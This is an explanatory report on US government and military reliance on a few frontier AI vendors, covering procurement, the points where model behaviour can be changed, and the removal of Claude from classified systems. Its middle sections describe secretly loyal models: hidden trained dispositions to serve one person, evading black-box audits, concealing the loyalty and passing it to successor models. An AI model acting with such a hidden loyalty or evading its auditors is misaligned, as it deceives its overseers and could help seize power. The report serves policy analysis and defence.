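# Concentration of government and military AI use on a few model vendors

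## How governments buy and run frontier models

Between 2024 and 2026, the United States government came to use models from a handful of companies for much of its AI work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Few companies, called model vendors here, train and supply such models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta supply every chat model on USAi, the shared platform for federal agencies. Civil servants use the models to draft documents, write code and look up policy. The armed forces also use them in software that helps officers choose targets.

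Unlike most government purchases, which stay as they were on delivery, a rented model can behave differently a week later because the vendor, a cloud company or a contractor in between has changed something. Who could make such a change, how fast it would take effect and who would notice depend a good deal on how the government buys and deploys the model. These questions bear on the worry that whoever controls the models inside a government might hold leverage over it well before anyone tried to seize power.

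### The American buyers

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order, buys frontier models for the armed forces. In 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit between the company and the department. The CDAO was once independent, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had taken it over by December 2025.

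A team in Michael's directorate built GenAI.mil, the War Department's AI portal. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Michael promised it to three million employees, service members and contractors (War Department, 2025). By June 2026 the CDAO (2026) was calling it the department's official enterprise AI platform. Michael therefore oversees both the portal and the office that signed the Anthropic agreement.

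The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other federal agencies. It negotiates government-wide AI deals under the name OneGov. It also runs USAi, a platform that agencies can use for free, and decides which models appear there. GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* reported that officials described GSA as a "curator of sorts". The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes federal purchasing rules, but its rules on AI models don't cover national security systems.

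### The path of a request

GSA controls the USAi portal, and the Defense Department controls GenAI.mil. An analyst at a federal agency who wants a summary of a long report can type the request into one of these portals, which offers a menu of models and places a system prompt ahead of the request. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that accompanies everything the user types and that the user normally does not see. USAi's *API Documentation* quotes some of the lines GSA uses in its chat window. One describes the model as a helpful assistant working for a government agency, and another directs it to steer users quickly away from polarising topics. Agency programmers can also connect their own applications directly to the models, in which case USAi makes them fully responsible for security and safety.

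Some requests, especially military ones, also or instead pass through the software of an integrator, a contractor that builds a vendor's model into a government system. Palantir is the prominent example. Its Maven Smart System, a command and control platform, combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web to produce targeting recommendations. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The platform's tools include models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The integrator can decide which documents to send with an analyst's request, which model receives it and how much of the answer the analyst sees, and the analyst may not know whose model produced that answer.

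The assembled text then goes to a cloud host, the company whose data centre runs the model. USAi uses Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The host owns the machines, administers the accounts and can screen the text going into and out of the model. It can also block a vendor's access to the vendor's own models. Amazon, for example, runs each vendor's models in dedicated accounts that the vendor cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

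The model comes last. It consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, which the vendor produced and usually keeps secret. The answer travels back along the same route, so each party on the way has a second chance to block or alter it.

In June 2026, GSA published a draft contract clause on language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the clause's separate duties for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. These duties would apply even to companies that have no direct contract with the government.

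### Five places where behaviour can change

**Training** is the slowest of the five. To change a model's weights, the vendor must train it further and deliver a new version, which usually takes weeks or months. The cloud host then sets the schedule for replacing the old version. In Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies, Microsoft keeps a released version's weights fixed and normally retires the version eighteen months after its commercial launch. It sends notices at least 60 and 30 days before retirement, and customers can usually test the successor inside the government cloud for about the last 30 days. Microsoft then automatically moves standard deployments to a matching successor, if one exists, as it did on 31 March 2026 when it switched users of a 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Customers with reserved capacity must migrate themselves. In Azure's OpenAI service generally, a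 customer may either accept automatic updates or stay on one version until it retires, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

So the customer learns that the model has changed, but learning how it has changed is much harder. Nobody can identify a new disposition by inspecting a model's billions of parameters, so the buyer has to rely on the vendor's summary and on tests. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes GSA's USAi console, where agencies can run standard test suites and compare models side by side, though these tests can miss changes their designers didn't think to look for.

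A new **system prompt** takes effect with the next request, with no retraining and no change to the model's name on the menu. The vendor may have added one in its own product, and so may the portal's operator, the integrator and the agency's programmers. If one of them inserted a sentence telling the model to treat a certain office's figures as authoritative, every summary the analyst received would lean slightly toward those figures but still read fluently.

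The main disclosure rule for federal agencies is a memorandum by the director of OMB, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary card on the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also request system prompts, filters and the changes that a reseller or integrator has made, if they think they need them. Vought wrote the memorandum to keep ideological bias out of federal models, so it is poorly suited to detecting covert control. It also exempts national security systems, which include the most sensitive uses, though it encourages their owners to apply it where practicable.

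**Filters** are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An operator can adjust them without changing the model's weights, and the adjustment takes effect almost immediately. Applications that connect to OpenAI's and xAI's models through USAi get Azure's standard filter, which covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. When the filter blocks a request, the application receives an error message. USAi adds nothing to the vendors' own guardrails for Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models.

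Customers are more likely to notice a tightened filter than a loosened one, because users complain about refusals but rarely about missing warnings. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem after hearing about it. A loosened filter can go unnoticed for a long time. In Azure Government, Microsoft also enables only part of its abuse monitoring and leaves agencies to take their own measures against misuse.

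**Hosting and access** controls take effect fastest and most visibly. Whoever runs the machines or administers the accounts can cut a customer off within minutes. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model. The government can do the same on its own portals. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi the same day in February 2026 that the President told agencies to stop using them.

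A vendor that cannot reach the machines running its model may still set conditions on the model's use through the host. AWS's *Data retention* lists human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on Amazon's commercial cloud. Anthropic set the condition, but Amazon's staff carry out the review and Anthropic does not receive the text. Amazon's software enforces the condition by returning an error to customers who have not consented.

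**Contract terms** bind people but do not change the model, so a clause that forbids a use does not make the model refuse it. The limits in Anthropic's usage policy for defence work, for example, were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. New terms typically take weeks or months to negotiate and start on a date both sides know. The contracting officer sees them, but the analyst using the model probably does not.

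Contract terms can also require vendors to disclose the other kinds of change. GSA's June draft asked contractors for 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing a model or a company in the supply chain. It asked for notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful, and for immediate notice of emergency changes. GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its normal rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava 2026) recommends the clause to private buyers because it combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer.

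The draft is a real improvement on a bare announcement that a model will disappear, but it has gaps. The seven-day period starts only when the contractor identifies the change, which gives contractors a reason not to look closely. A rewritten system prompt triggers the 30-day duty only if the contractor judges it material. The draft also leaves out models inside common commercial products such as word processors.

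### Four forms of deployment

Where the model runs largely determines how many of these controls a vendor keeps. In a vendor-hosted deployment, the agency uses the vendor's service on machines the vendor manages. OpenAI offers this directly, and announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had obtained federal authorisation at the "Moderate" level (OpenAI, 2026). In a government cloud, a cloud company runs the model in a part of its network reserved for government customers. A classified cloud is more closed, and an air-gapped one has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks. The court in Anthropic's lawsuit found that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Defense Department's systems. An agency may also run a model on its own hardware, using either a licensed copy or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone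 may download.

The table shows what the model vendor keeps in each case.

| Form of deployment | Training | System prompt | Filters | Hosting and access | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | Yes | Yes; the customer can add its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government cloud | Through new versions | Seldom | Partly; the host has its own | Only through the host | Yes |
| Classified or air-gapped cloud | Through new versions that the customer accepts | No | Only those delivered with the model | No | Yes |
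| Government-owned hardware | Through new versions that the customer installs | No | Only those delivered with the model | No | Yes; for open weights, the public licence |

The entries for government cloud describe cases where the vendor and host are different companies. Google is both when it serves Gemini from its own cloud, so it keeps nearly all the control it would have over a vendor-hosted service. Any control that a vendor loses passes to the host, the integrator or the agency, any of which could misuse it.

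Training is the one way a vendor can still influence a model on the government's most isolated machines, because whatever the vendor trained into the weights remains there. Isolation stops the vendor from interfering later, but it also prevents the vendor from sending a quick correction.

### Why few companies supply frontier models

Cost is the first reason most governments do not train their own frontier models. Training one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and staff who are in short supply. The only companies that attempt it are those that can raise billions of dollars.

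A company that has such a model still needs permission to sell it for sensitive work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. Cloud services need separate accreditation. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews their security and authorises them at Low, Moderate or High level, and the Defense Department has a further scale of Impact Levels. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that the version of Gemini on GenAI.mil is cleared for Impact Level 5, which allows it to handle controlled unclassified information, meaning information that is sensitive but not secret.

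In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving certain AI services priority in 20x, a faster approval process for cloud services that it was already piloting. To qualify under GSA (2025), a service must already be in demand within the government, be on GSA's main purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise, for which more than five large agencies had shown demand, was first on the list FedRAMP published. Priority shortens the wait, but a rule that favours services agencies already want will tend to favour companies they already know. A newcomer with a good model but no federal customers has to wait behind those companies.

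Newcomers can get around the accreditation barrier by selling through a host or reseller that is already accredited. Vought's memorandum describes such indirect purchases as common. They give agencies access to more models but put another company between the agency and the developer. According to the memorandum, what an agency can then find out or get changed depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Accreditation also limits an agency that wants to drop a vendor quickly, because it can move only to a model that has already passed the same reviews at the same level.

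## The argument that control of government AI could help a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. A seizure of power means taking control of a state unconstitutionally, whether soldiers do it overnight or officials do it over months by ignoring courts and elections. The paper is mostly about AI more capable than the systems of 2025, and it discusses presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies more than purchasing. Applying its argument to today's vendors therefore requires further reasoning.

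### Replacing the people a coup needs

Anyone trying to seize control of a country needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to issue orders and technicians to keep the networks running, and any of them may refuse. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Officials can also resist quietly, by losing a file or asking for an instruction in writing, and a large bureaucracy slows down whatever its leaders want, good or bad.

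Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The effect depends on which work AI takes over. If a model drafts the arrest warrants but police officers still make the arrests, the officers can still refuse. If AI also directs the drones around the parliament building, the plotter needs almost no one's cooperation.

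An AI workforce that obeyed the law would be no use to a plotter, so the argument also requires AI that obeys a person. Leaders of a government or an army could install systems that answer only to them, an arrangement called singular loyalty. They could do this openly, in the name of efficiency and a clear chain of command. But the head of an AI company would probably have to rely on a secret loyalty, which is a model's trained but hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A hypothetical example is military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Making AI reliably do what its developers or users want does not remove the danger. Forethought points out that a model that faithfully serves a plotter is also catastrophic.

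The remaining concern in the paper is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in a government might have sole use of a system far better than any other at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could use it to build up their power until they were ready to act. Under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A month's head start gives little advantage while rivals have models nearly as good, but it could give a large one if a new model could break into systems that everyone else still believed secure.

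Davidson has put the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at about 10%, according to the notes for *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. This estimate is one researcher's judgement and includes coups in which a vendor plays no part.

A vendor's position could help someone seize power only if the government depends on the vendor's models so heavily that a change to them would affect what the government does. That person must also be able to make the change, and it must help them at a moment when the rest of the state would otherwise resist. They would then have pre-positioned leverage, which is control over government systems that exists before a seizure of power and could help in one. This leverage can arise without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally,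 distinguishes a deliberate coup from an unintentional one, in which governments come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. It treats that dependence as a danger in its own right.

### What the authors and their successors recommend

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a plotter who had corrupted one provider's model would control only part of the government's AI. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to supervise frontier projects more closely. They say companies should forbid misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties.

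Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, repeat the advice to diversify. They add that governments should get the tools for evaluating a system from someone other than its supplier, because an attacker who can tamper with a model's training may also be able to tamper with the program that monitors it.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, suggests having models from different companies work on the same problem and check each other's answers. A secret loyalty has to be planted, and one person is unlikely to manage that at every leading company, so the other models should expose the disloyal one. This fails if an attacker reaches all the companies, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no rival's model can check its model's work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not to happen.

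Buying from several vendors does little to stop a president from seizing power, because the president commands the agencies whichever company's model they use. Forethought's *Policy ideas* addresses that case more directly by proposing comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to special courts or congressional committees when an AI system behaves suspiciously, and limits on how much autonomous force any one person can command. The only specific American rule on autonomous weapons at present is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. Forethought therefore wants Congress to put limits into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway.

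### Who could use a vendor's position

Of the people who might attempt such a plot, a vendor's leaders start with the most advantages. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) observes that senior executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own conduct. They may also have access to versions of a model trained without the usual refusals. But a chief executive would need people to prepare the data and run the training, and every engineer who knew about it would be a possible witness, at least until AI can do that work. The altered model would then have to pass the customer's tests and be deployed in important systems. Even then, the chief executive commands no troops, so the plot would need either a very capable model in military systems or a general who had joined it.

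An insider, such as an engineer on the training team, has direct access to the data and weights and attracts less attention than an executive would. But any change the insider makes to the model has to get past colleagues and survive any later training. Banerjee thinks this will probably be too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI. An insider who gets caught may go to prison, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied the main US computer-crime statute to an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model. An insider in such a plot would more likely be working for someone else, since a lone engineer is unlikely to end up ruling a country. Tampering is easier at an integrator or a portal operator, where permission to edit a system prompt may be enough.

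A head of government already commands soldiers and agencies, and would want a vendor to make its model stop refusing orders or secretly favour the person in office. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists ways an American administration could put pressure on a vendor, including federal contracts, export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement and the security authorisations that products need before agencies can buy them. An explicit threat may be unnecessary, since companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. The paper gives the example of Biden administration officials who pressed social media platforms to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure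 was constitutional. Corrupting a model is very different from deleting posts, and it would stay secret only if everyone at the company who carried it out kept quiet.

The federal bodies that could look for such a bias, including the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are also part of the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

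An outside intruder, most plausibly a foreign intelligence service, would have to break into the company or recruit someone there, then avoid detection until the altered model was in use. Discovery could damage diplomatic relations and lead to retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne still judge states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, and insiders moderately likely. But their ranking covers every kind of tampering, including attacks unrelated to a seizure of power, such as a foreign state's attempt to blind American intelligence. In a domestic seizure of power, an intruder would probably matter most as an accomplice.

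### Stopping a service, changing it openly and changing it covertly

Stopping a hosted service is quick but conspicuous. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, note that the mere possibility of withdrawal changes a supplier's bargaining power once an institution has built its work around one family of models. But threatening to withdraw is a poor way to prepare a coup, because the threat would alert the government to an opponent and give it reason to find another supplier. Withdrawal would be more useful during the coup. If the plotters' units kept their planning software while loyal units lost theirs, a few hours of confusion might be enough for the coup to succeed.

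A vendor can also change a model's behaviour openly, for example by announcing new restrictions or releasing a new version. Such changes affect what an army can do even when the vendor means no harm, and staff gradually adjust their expectations to whatever the model permits, as Wei and Shu point out. But users can see an open change and object to it. Before a seizure of power, such a change is useful to a plotter only if it looks lawful or if objecting achieves nothing. A head of government might produce a legal opinion and make vendors drop their limits on domestic surveillance. Officials could then watch the opposition for months before anyone called it a coup.

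Victims cannot react to a covert change in a model if they don't know about it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests are fairly good at catching sabotage, and repeated questions on political topics will usually reveal a broad ideological bias. A narrow loyalty is harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only query a model mostly missed such a loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured, and that monitoring the training data worked much better. A model with a narrow loyalty might leave a favoured general out of an intelligence summary about a plot, or rank a rival's candidates last for a sensitive post, and each instance would look like an ordinary mistake.

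A line in a system prompt could do some of this today, but anyone with access to the prompt could read it. A loyalty trained into the model would not appear in the prompt, though it is harder to get right. Banerjee sets out three conditions for such a loyalty to cause catastrophic harm. First, the training must produce the intended loyalty and not a cruder disposition that people would notice. Second, the model must be able to hide the loyalty. Third, the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to be useful to its principal, which is this literature's term for the person or group it serves.

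Banerjee expects the last condition to hold once AI can conduct AI research by itself, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a Forethought note, sets a similar threshold, when AI matches human experts at such research.

Defenders would also have some advantages. Banerjee estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 people counting every technical insider with access to training, so auditors could test for loyalty to each of them by name. Exposing one plot might also permanently stop whoever was behind it, although Banerjee concedes that this works less well against foreign states.

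### Objections and replies

Most of these systems still advise people, who then decide. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason that the tools' internal configurations were "highly unlikely" to pose a risk to national security. That view is reasonable for software that summarises reports, because a slanted summary does not directly coerce anyone. But advice does influence decisions, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues, because a model that drafts a list of policy options also determines their order. A supplier can in effect settle what the options are while a human remains formally in charge, although this kind of influence falls well short of a coup.

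A better reply is that agencies are choosing suppliers and reorganising their work around models now, while the models are taking on more of that work. Anyone who controls a model that only gives advice may still control it when it starts to carry out tasks. Chilson also expected the Defense Department, which had made equal awards to several companies, to compare their models' results and drop the inferior ones. That should catch a model that performs badly in general, but it will reveal a narrow loyalty only if the department runs the same sensitive task through more than one model and somebody investigates the differences.

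Agencies could also go back to older methods for much of their office work, and GSA's same-day suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi showed how quickly an agency can stop using a vendor. Going back gets harder once the people who knew the old method have left, or once the workload has grown because of AI. An intelligence unit that uses AI to review ten times as many intercepts as before cannot read them all by hand. Wei and Shu therefore want every military system to have a planned way of working without its usual model. This would protect the armed forces if a model were withdrawn, but an agency that has noticed nothing wrong would have no reason to switch.

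The objection that vendors can restrain an abusive government is harder to answer. If the head of government is the person most able to seize power, a company that can refuse is a safeguard, and taking control away from vendors would remove it. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) defends the company against the charge that such a refusal is anti-democratic. According to Platformer, a senior department official told CNN in response that legality is the department's responsibility as the end user.

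Forethought concludes that companies are badly placed to police government use. Contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what officials ask or what the model answers, and much of the work is classified. A government can also punish a company that refuses, or buy from one that doesn't. A company able to refuse an abusive government could also refuse a lawful one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, warn against trusting either the Pentagon or Anthropic to act in the public's interest, and say that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should pass laws against it.

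That is the right long-term answer, but it offers little protection against a leader who has stopped obeying the law. The objection is therefore still partly valid, though only for refusals made in public. When a vendor turns down a contract or publishes what its model will not do, courts, Congress and voters can judge the dispute. A vendor can refuse in these ways without being able to alter a government's model in secret, and a government could remove that ability while leaving vendors free to refuse.

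If a refusal to help overthrow a civilian government were trained into a model's weights, the model would keep refusing on a classified network that its vendor could not reach, which is where a refusal might matter. But a private company would have decided what counts as an overthrow. Forethought proposes a minimal set of such limits, which should be worked out through many borderline cases and have broad public support.

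### Five questions for every case

Wei and Shu offer military buyers a test, which is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A covertly altered model could pass this test because the mission would carry on as usual. Five questions also cover covert alteration.

1. Who can change the model? The answer may include the host, the integrator and the agency as well as the vendor, along with anyone able to compel them.
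2. How fast could they do it? A change that takes minutes could help on the day of a coup, while one that takes months is useful only to someone who planned ahead.
3. How many systems would it reach? A person, team or company able to change or stop AI across many systems at once is a single point of control.
4. Who would notice, and do they answer to the person who benefits?
5. How long would replacement take? The leverage lasts until a substitute is working, so the time before anyone notices counts too. If an agency needs three days to discover a change and four months to replace the model, a plotter who needs a week has plenty of time.

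## Frontier models on US military networks

In 2026 the Defense Department had to replace a model on which much of its classified work depended. The case gives some evidence of how long a replacement takes, which nobody knows for most government systems. Officials set a deadline, users complained to reporters, and a senior official eventually gave a figure for how much of the work had moved.

### Four contracts and one classified model

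In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to the US military's classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS identifies Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models there. Palantir connects its customers' data to language models through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Commercial customers can pick a model from a catalogue, but the choice on classified networks was much narrower.

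The department then spread its contracts more widely. In June 2025 the CDAO, its central AI office, gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million, and on 14 July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The CDAO (2025) wanted the companies to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. Spending would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option in all four contracts (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*). These were small sums for the larger vendors. OpenAI had just reported annualised revenue of $10 billion, so the full award was about 2% of a year's revenue, and the threat of losing it would not have worried the company much.

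The vendors received equal awards, but the military did not use their models equally. In mid-February 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model on classified systems, where the military reached it through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran on unclassified systems. On those systems, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations) could reach commercial models through an Army workspace built on software from the contractor Ask Sage. Other offices had models inside Advana, the department's data platform.

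### GenAI.mil

The War Department intended GenAI.mil to offer models from several vendors, but Gemini was the only one available for almost nine months. In December 2025, shortly after the launch, the department signed an agreement with xAI and promised that Grok would arrive soon. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Both companies' models went live on 31 August 2026. Engineers had started work on ChatGPT Mil, the military version, in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Although the department and the vendors all wanted the models on the portal, adding them took about six months for ChatGPT and eight for Grok, and only for unclassified work. Claude was also on the original list, but the dispute over Anthropic's usage limits ended that plan, according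 to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the portal's total above one million unique users after two months. The total had passed 1.3 million by 1 May and 1.7 million by 31 August, out of more than three million personnel, according to the department's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*. These counts include everyone who has tried the portal even once, so they can only rise, and they don't measure how many people rely on it in a normal week. The department also reported tens of millions of prompts in the first five months. Across 1.3 million users, that averages between 15 and 75 prompts each, or at most about one every two days.

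Some users found the portal limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems. The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it. The last complaint seems to conflict with the department's claim in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, unless the official and the department meant different things by "agents". Another official was more enthusiastic and refused to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once.

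The War Department's *Department of War Launches OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the work the new model would support. Gemini's users did similar work, so a covert change to Gemini in the spring of 2026 would mostly have altered drafts of unclassified documents that someone else was going to read. Such a change would have reached more people than a change to any other model the department was running, but it would have been of little help to a coup. A model that thousands of planners consult could still bias many decisions over a year or two.

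### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced that seven companies would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense reported, so accounts written that day differ on the number. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, above the Level 5 at which GenAI.mil operates. The department said in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it was building an architecture that would prevent "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave.

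Of the eight companies with agreements, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train frontier models that the department was already using on unclassified networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud hosts and NVIDIA mainly as a chipmaker, though some of them also train models. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A commander who wanted to replace Claude that summer therefore probably had three serious candidates.

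Warren (2026) also complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow all lawful operational use, the term Anthropic had refused. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language. Two of them had reached earlier agreements, xAI in February and OpenAI on 28 February, just as the department was breaking with Anthropic.

Signing an agreement did not automatically put a company's models into service. After OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had signed, CSIS wrote that it was still unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The table separates the models the military was reported to be using from the companies that had agreed to supply the classified networks.

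| Date | Unclassified networks | Classified networks: models in use | Classified networks: companies with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Gemini on GenAI.mil; other commercial models on older platforms | Claude | Anthropic |
| Mid-February 2026 | Gemini on GenAI.mil; ChatGPT and Grok elsewhere | Claude | Anthropic |
| 1 May 2026 | Gemini on GenAI.mil; ChatGPT and Grok elsewhere | Claude, during its removal | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection |
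| 10 September 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | ChatGPT and Grok in Maven; Claude in the work that had not yet moved | The same eight |

### What Claude did in Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System now shows commanders a live map that combines many data sources. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since grown considerably.

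In a typical targeting sequence, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box on the user's screen. After the user selects one, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user then chooses, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about ten times what had been possible without it.

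Claude worked alongside the vision models and let analysts ask questions in ordinary language. A language model in this position can also suggest what an enemy intends, propose courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir's tools allow users to load their own documents, set up assistants for particular jobs and build automated functions without writing code. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced vision models for Maven, estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, Maven's users had good reason to want a language model, and until 2026 Claude was the only one they had.

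Maven has fewer users than GenAI.mil, but they do more consequential work. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months, and CSIS estimates from that claim that Maven had about 80,000 users by May 2026, though this is not an official count. Every combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

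### Replacing Claude

Officials knew before ordering Claude's removal that it would cause problems. In February, one conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A senior official told Axios that disentangling the department would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that Anthropic would face consequences for it (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

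On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk anyway, which allows the government to exclude the company from sensitive systems. He gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The department's dependence on Claude therefore did not give Anthropic enough bargaining power to keep its terms. Anthropic also could not shut Claude down on the department's systems, so it had no way to speed up the break or punish the department for it. The military continued to use Claude in the war against Iran after the designation.

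Much of what is known about the early months comes from Reuters interviews with officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, published in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had been doing, such as searching large datasets. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Others had built agents to sift through data and would have to rebuild them for a different model. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

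A technologist at the Pentagon said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the order to remove Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Another official said staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end their career over the matter. These people liked Claude and resented the order, so they probably exaggerate the difficulty somewhat. Still, their accounts show that the speed of a removal depends on the willingness of thousands of people to carry it out.

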